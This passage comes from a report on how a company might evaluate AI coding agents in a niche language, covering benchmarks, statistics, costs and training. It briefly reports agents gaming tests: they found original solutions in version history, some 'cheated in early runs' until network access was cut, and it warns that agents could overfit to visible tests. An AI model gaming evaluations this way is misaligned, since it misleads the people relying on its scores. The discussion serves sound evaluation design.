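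The second trial adds documentation and a skill file. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* (2026) gives results from March for 21 tasks in Next.js, another web framework, with and without a file of documentation. With the file, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15 tasks to all 21 and Kimi K2.5 from 4 to 11, but MiniMax M2.7 only from 11 to 13. The higher figures include "additional" tasks that passed with the documentation, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt. In the Rails tests, extra documentation hardly changed Luna's success rate, though Luna used more of the framework's own functions. Documentation should help more with a proprietary language, because many facts about it are missing from the models' training data, which already covers Rails well.

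Grammar checks come third because an agent that can run the compiler will find most syntax errors itself, and because constrained decoding is usually practical only for a company that runs its own model, as SAP does. A simpler option is a script that rejects forbidden commands before the agent submits its work. Such a script is most useful where compiling is slow or needs a shared system.

Training a model is the last option to try, because it costs the most and a better general model can make the result obsolete. Training also needs tested examples and a reliable way to score programs, which the company will have only if it has done the earlier trials properly.

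### Building a test from past work

To compare the trials, the company needs its own test, and the best source of tasks is work its programmers have already done. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, describes how the software company Databricks built such a test. They chose recent, human-written changes that affected only a few parts of the code and came with good tests. For each change, they removed the tests and rewrote the description to state the problem but not the solution. When the agent signalled that it had finished, the testing software saved the agent's code, put the tests back and ran them.

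The team checked every task by hand and rewrote some of the tests. One test had required an exact piece of text, so good solutions failed if they worded their output differently. Some early scores also looked too good. The agents could find the original solution in the project's version history, so the team cut off access to it.

Agents still need some tests they can run while they work. Suppose the insurer's task is to give a 5% discount to customers with at least two policies. A visible test might check that a customer with two policies pays $95 instead of $100. The hidden tests could include a customer whose second policy has expired and one whose discount comes to a fraction of a cent. If the agent could see these cases, it might write code that handles only them. The task description must make the right answer clear in each case, or the hidden tests will measure how well the agent guesses.

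Old programs in proprietary languages often have no tests. The company can then record real inputs, run both the agent's version and its programmers' version on them, and compare the results. It should also divide the tasks into a practice set and a final set. Whoever writes the skill file can study failures in the practice set, but writing it to fix failures in the final set would raise the score without necessarily helping on new work.

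### What 50 tasks can show

If an assistant passes 40 of 50 tasks, its score is 80%, but its true success rate on work of this kind could be quite different. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for it:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks passed, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the top of the fraction is 0.838 ± 0.117 and the bottom is 1.077, so the interval runs from 67% to 89%. The company would need around 250 tasks to narrow it to about 5 points on either side. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends this formula for tests of 15 to 100 pass-or-fail tasks. Simulations showed that bootstrap intervals, a popular alternative, are usually too narrow on tests this small.

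A second assistant that passes 46 of 50 tasks has an interval of 81% to 97%, which overlaps with the first assistant's interval. But if both attempted the same tasks, the company can learn more from the tasks that only one of them passed. Two equally good assistants should each pass about half of these, like heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. The table shows two ways assistant A could pass 40 tasks and assistant B 46.

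| Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Chance of a split at least this uneven if A and B are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 6 | 3% |
| 36 | 4 | 10 | 18% |

Although the totals are the same, the first result is fairly good evidence that B is better, and the second is weak evidence. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which the free statistics program *evalci* (2026) uses when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. Arawjo prefers a slightly less cautious version, which gives 1.6% and 12%.

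Paired comparison helps because average scores usually vary far more between tasks than between good agents. In *UserSWE* (2026), which gave 11 agents the same 72 tasks, average scores had a standard deviation of 0.283 across tasks and only 0.073 across agents. Small differences are still hard to detect, however. *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* (Plantenberg and Damonte, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 523 tasks. Opus solved 53 that Gemini didn't, and Gemini solved 40 that Opus didn't. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

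An agent's score also varies between runs of the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each setup ten times on 500 bug reports, and a setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A typical standard deviation was about 1.5 points. On 50 similar tasks, it would be √10 times as large, or almost 5 points. The company should therefore run each task several times, perhaps three, and average the runs for each task before comparing assistants. It would still learn less from three runs of 50 tasks than from one run of 150 different tasks. It should also fix the number of runs in advance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that picking the best run afterwards biases the result.

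The company has to test each agent program with the model it will use. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the ranking of agent programs reversed when the model changed.

### Success and cost in Kotlin and Rails

The most accurate assistant isn't always the best value. The website for Kotlin, a programming language that JetBrains develops, lists results from November 20 for 13 combinations of agent and model (Kotlin, 2026). The benchmark has 100 tasks, mostly bug fixes and restructuring of existing code, and 30 come from JetBrains' private code. Each agent attempts every task three times with a limit of 30 minutes, and a separate system then runs the tests. Agents have no network access during the public tasks because some cheated in early runs.

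To weigh success against cost, the company has to estimate what a failure costs. If c is the cost of an attempt, p the success rate and F the cost of having a programmer do the task after the agent fails, the average total is

c + (1 − p) · F

The last two columns of the table apply this to five of the Kotlin results. At $100 an hour, $5 pays for three minutes of a programmer's time and $50 pays for half an hour.

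| Model | Success rate | Cost per task | Total if a failure costs $5 | Total if a failure costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | $2.08 | $13.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | $2.64 | $3.96 | $15.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | $0.22 | $1.82 | $16.22 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | $0.08 | $1.70 | $16.23 |
| GPT 6 Luna | 54.3% | $0.02 | $2.31 | $22.87 |

DeepSeek is a better choice than Opus if a failure costs less than $10, and Opus is better above that. Luna is by far the cheapest per attempt, but it is the best of the five only if a failure costs less than about 45 cents. The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure and that the success rates are exact. With 100 tasks, the 1.6-point gap between Opus and Fable could easily be due to chance.

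Price per token is a poor guide to cost per task. On Databricks' own tasks, Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet therefore cost more per task ($2.09 against $1.94), and it completed fewer of the tasks (81% against 87%). Gaba and colleagues also found that the same model could cost more than twice as much in one agent program as in another, with no difference in quality.

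Kotlin is a widely used language, so the insurer can't use its leaderboard to decide which model to buy. The leaderboard does show how soon a test can become too easy. In the first version, from July 2026, the best agent solved 90 of 105 tasks, according to JetBrains (2026), and a harder set of tasks replaced that version within months. JetBrains also sells Junie, one of the agents in the comparison.

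Community members had been saying how well AI worked with Rails, but the Rails Foundation wanted more than anecdotes, so it hired the consultancy Evil Martians to measure it (*Agents on Rails*, 2026). In the first stage, each model attempted 21 small tasks in a real application three times. By early September, Kryukov and Petrov had tested 17 models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, at total costs of $75 and $120 respectively. GLM 5.3 Flash succeeded in 52 runs for $3.31.

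For each task, Rails has a built-in function that solves the central problem, but the task description doesn't name it. The hidden tests accept any program that behaves correctly, and a separate measure records whether the model used the built-in function. Fable 5.1 did so in 41% of its runs, and no earlier model had exceeded 35%. In many other runs, the models wrote their own replacements for built-in Rails features, which a company would have to maintain as extra code. The insurer could similarly record how often an assistant uses the company's own library. It could also use the newer scoring method in Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI*, which gives a program zero if it fails any required test and extra credit for passing optional ones.

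### When training still pays

Training makes most sense in four situations. One is when the code may not leave the company's premises, which rules out using a commercial model over the internet. Even then, the company should first test an open model without training it. Qwen 3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a company's own hardware, scored 76% in the Rails benchmark (Ruby on Rails, 2026). An older version, Qwen 3.6 27B, solved 38.9% of the tasks that Plantenberg and Damonte used, while GPT-5.5 solved 51.5%, but each Qwen run cost 3% as much. The gap in tasks solved would probably be wider in a language that barely appears in small models' training data.

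The second situation is fast code completion in an editor, as with the small models for Pharo. The third is a language whose programs an agent can't run, for example because they work only on a machine controlling a factory. The model then gets no error messages, so more of the knowledge has to be in its weights or its prompt. The fourth is a very large number of similar tasks, where small savings on each can add up to more than the cost of training.

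Against this, the next general model may overtake the trained one, as happened in q within about a year. To judge the risk, the company can calculate how long training takes to pay for itself:

months = T / (n · g · F − u)

T is the initial cost of data, staff and computing, n is the number of tasks a month, and g is the increase in the success rate over the best general model with a skill file. F is again the cost of a failure, and u is the monthly cost of maintaining the trained model. Suppose training costs $150,000 and maintenance $5,000 a month, the trained model's success rate is 10 percentage points higher, a failure costs $50, and both models cost the same to run. The trained model then saves an average of $5 per task. The last column shows what happens if a new general model matches the trained model's success rate after a year.

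| Tasks a month | Net saving a month | Time to break even | Result after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0 | Never | $150,000 loss |
| 2,000 | $5,000 | 30 months | $90,000 loss |
| 5,000 | $20,000 | 7.5 months | $90,000 gain |

With 30 programmers, 2,000 tasks a month is about three per programmer per working day, so the insurer would probably lose money. The result depends heavily on g. If a better skill file cut the trained model's lead from 10 points to 5, even 5,000 tasks a month would save only $7,500 a month after maintenance, and the insurer would need 20 months to break even. Either way, it could reuse the tests and training examples with a newer model, so part of the investment would keep its value.

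The formula doesn't apply if the rules forbid outside models altogether. The comparison is then with an untrained open model, which may be much weaker and which the company can replace when it chooses.

### Problems that tests miss

A program that passes every test can still be wrong or too slow. A program that takes five milliseconds to look up each policy finishes a test with ten policies almost instantly, but needs nearly three hours for two million. Security holes are harder to find, since tests of normal use don't include attacks. The Kotlin team plans to add checks for code quality and security but hasn't yet.

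Records of how the agents worked show some of these problems. In 123 of its 523 runs, Opus 4.7 never ran anything to check its work, and 68 of those runs passed anyway. Gemini 3.5 Flash checked its work more often, but Plantenberg and Damonte found significant redundant code in 15.3% of its runs, compared with 6.5% for Opus. In one task that both models solved, Opus changed only the file that needed changing, while Gemini also edited four others. Gradle, which makes software for building programs, saw a similar difference when two agents fixed the same error in its documentation. Both fixes passed, but they differed in cost, speed and how ready they were to merge.

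Language models made the judgements about redundancy, so those percentages are approximate. Arawjo advises against running statistical tests directly on such judgements, even when the model usually agrees with people. On five-point rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was greatest when the usual measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers call almost perfect. To fix this, people can grade a random sample of the same answers and use their grades to correct the model's. In a rare language, the model may also judge code poorly, for the same reason that it writes code poorly.

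Human reviewers can find many of these faults, but companies with specialised languages have few qualified reviewers. On GitHub, the share of proposed changes that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). If the insurer has three experts who can each review five changes a day, agents that produce 40 a day will create a queue. Review can also cost far more than the model. Twenty minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs $33, about 40 times what Opus 5.5 costs per Kotlin task. The insurer should record how many minutes of review each accepted change takes, and prefer an assistant that makes small, clear changes even if it passes slightly fewer tests.

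If programmers write their requests in German or Japanese, the test tasks should be in that language too, with the abbreviations and company jargon they use. The company can also run the same tasks in English translation and compare the results, since translation helped some models and harmed others. Someone who reads the language well also needs to check the code comments, which tests don't check.

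### Whether to leave a niche language

Some teams have changed their tools to get better help from AI. In LeadDev's *The programming languages facing an AI-driven existential crisis* (2025), the head of technology at Wakelet, an education company, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept confusing the framework SolidJS with the more popular React. He moved from SolidStart, which builds on SolidJS, to Astro, a framework the model handled better.

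Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* that this could become a vicious circle for small languages. Models write popular languages better, so more people choose those languages and publish code in them, and the next models learn from that code. The researchers tested five models on 3,011 LeetCode problems in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% of the problems in Python, 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. In a second experiment, coding agents usually needed one or two rounds of correction with popular combinations of tools and often five to ten with niche ones.

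Gu and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that a language's popularity predicts success better than the model's ability does. In Rust, Qwen3-Turbo solved 2.2% of problems and DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.2%. The five models also had only one attempt at each problem and couldn't run their code. Agents have since done well in languages much rarer than Racket.

Data on which languages programmers choose are mixed. In August 2025, TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub. GitHub, which sells an AI assistant, presents this as evidence that AI is changing people's choices in *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*. InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026) reports that TypeScript grew by 66% in a year. But TypeScript was already popular, and several frameworks had made it their default, so its rise doesn't prove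 that AI was the cause. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), based on more than 30,000 programmers, found the ten most used languages mostly unchanged, while Rust rose to 12th. These rankings give no sign of a rush to Python, but a list of the most popular languages can't show whether small ones are disappearing.

Others argue that AI makes unusual languages more attractive. In Rails at Scale's *AI Coding Agents Are Removing Programming Language Barriers* (2025), a programmer who had used only Ruby for ten years describes contributing to C and C++ projects with AI's help, and starting on one in Rust. Ronacher (2026), in *Fast and Hard Code*, sees more people choosing Rust and the less common language Zig for programs that need to be fast, because they no longer have to master the language first. Both accounts are anecdotal, and C, C++ and Rust have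 plenty of public code. Still, the insurer's new employees may become productive in its language sooner if the assistant knows it well enough to teach them.

*Boring Tech May Become Irrelevant Tech* (2026) argues that companies no longer need to stick to popular languages, because the costs of training staff and rewriting old programs are falling towards zero. That claim is too strong for large business systems, where a rewrite can lose rules that nobody wrote down. Cheaper rewriting would also make it easier to leave a niche language, so it favours neither niche nor popular languages.

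How well an agent works also depends on tools and documentation, which a company can improve. Ronacher wrote earlier, in *A Language For Agents* (2026), that agents do much better in languages they have trained on, but that good tools and a stable language matter too. In his experience, agents could manage in Zig with the right documentation. They knew Swift well but struggled to build Apple apps in it because the build tools were awkward. The insurer could give its agents a single command that compiles a program, runs the tests and reports errors clearly. This would cost far less than a new language and would also help its programmers.

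Poor AI support alone is a weak reason to move an existing code base to another language. Moving two million lines could take years, and the test scores behind the decision might be out of date before the move was finished. A company that already wants to switch, because it can't hire programmers or the supplier is ending support, can reasonably count better AI support as an extra benefit. AI support is a stronger reason to choose a language for a new project, where nobody has to rewrite anything, and strongest as a reason to choose a library, which is easier to replace than a language. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) tested 170 libraries and found that models could be much better at using one library than another with similar functions and popularity.
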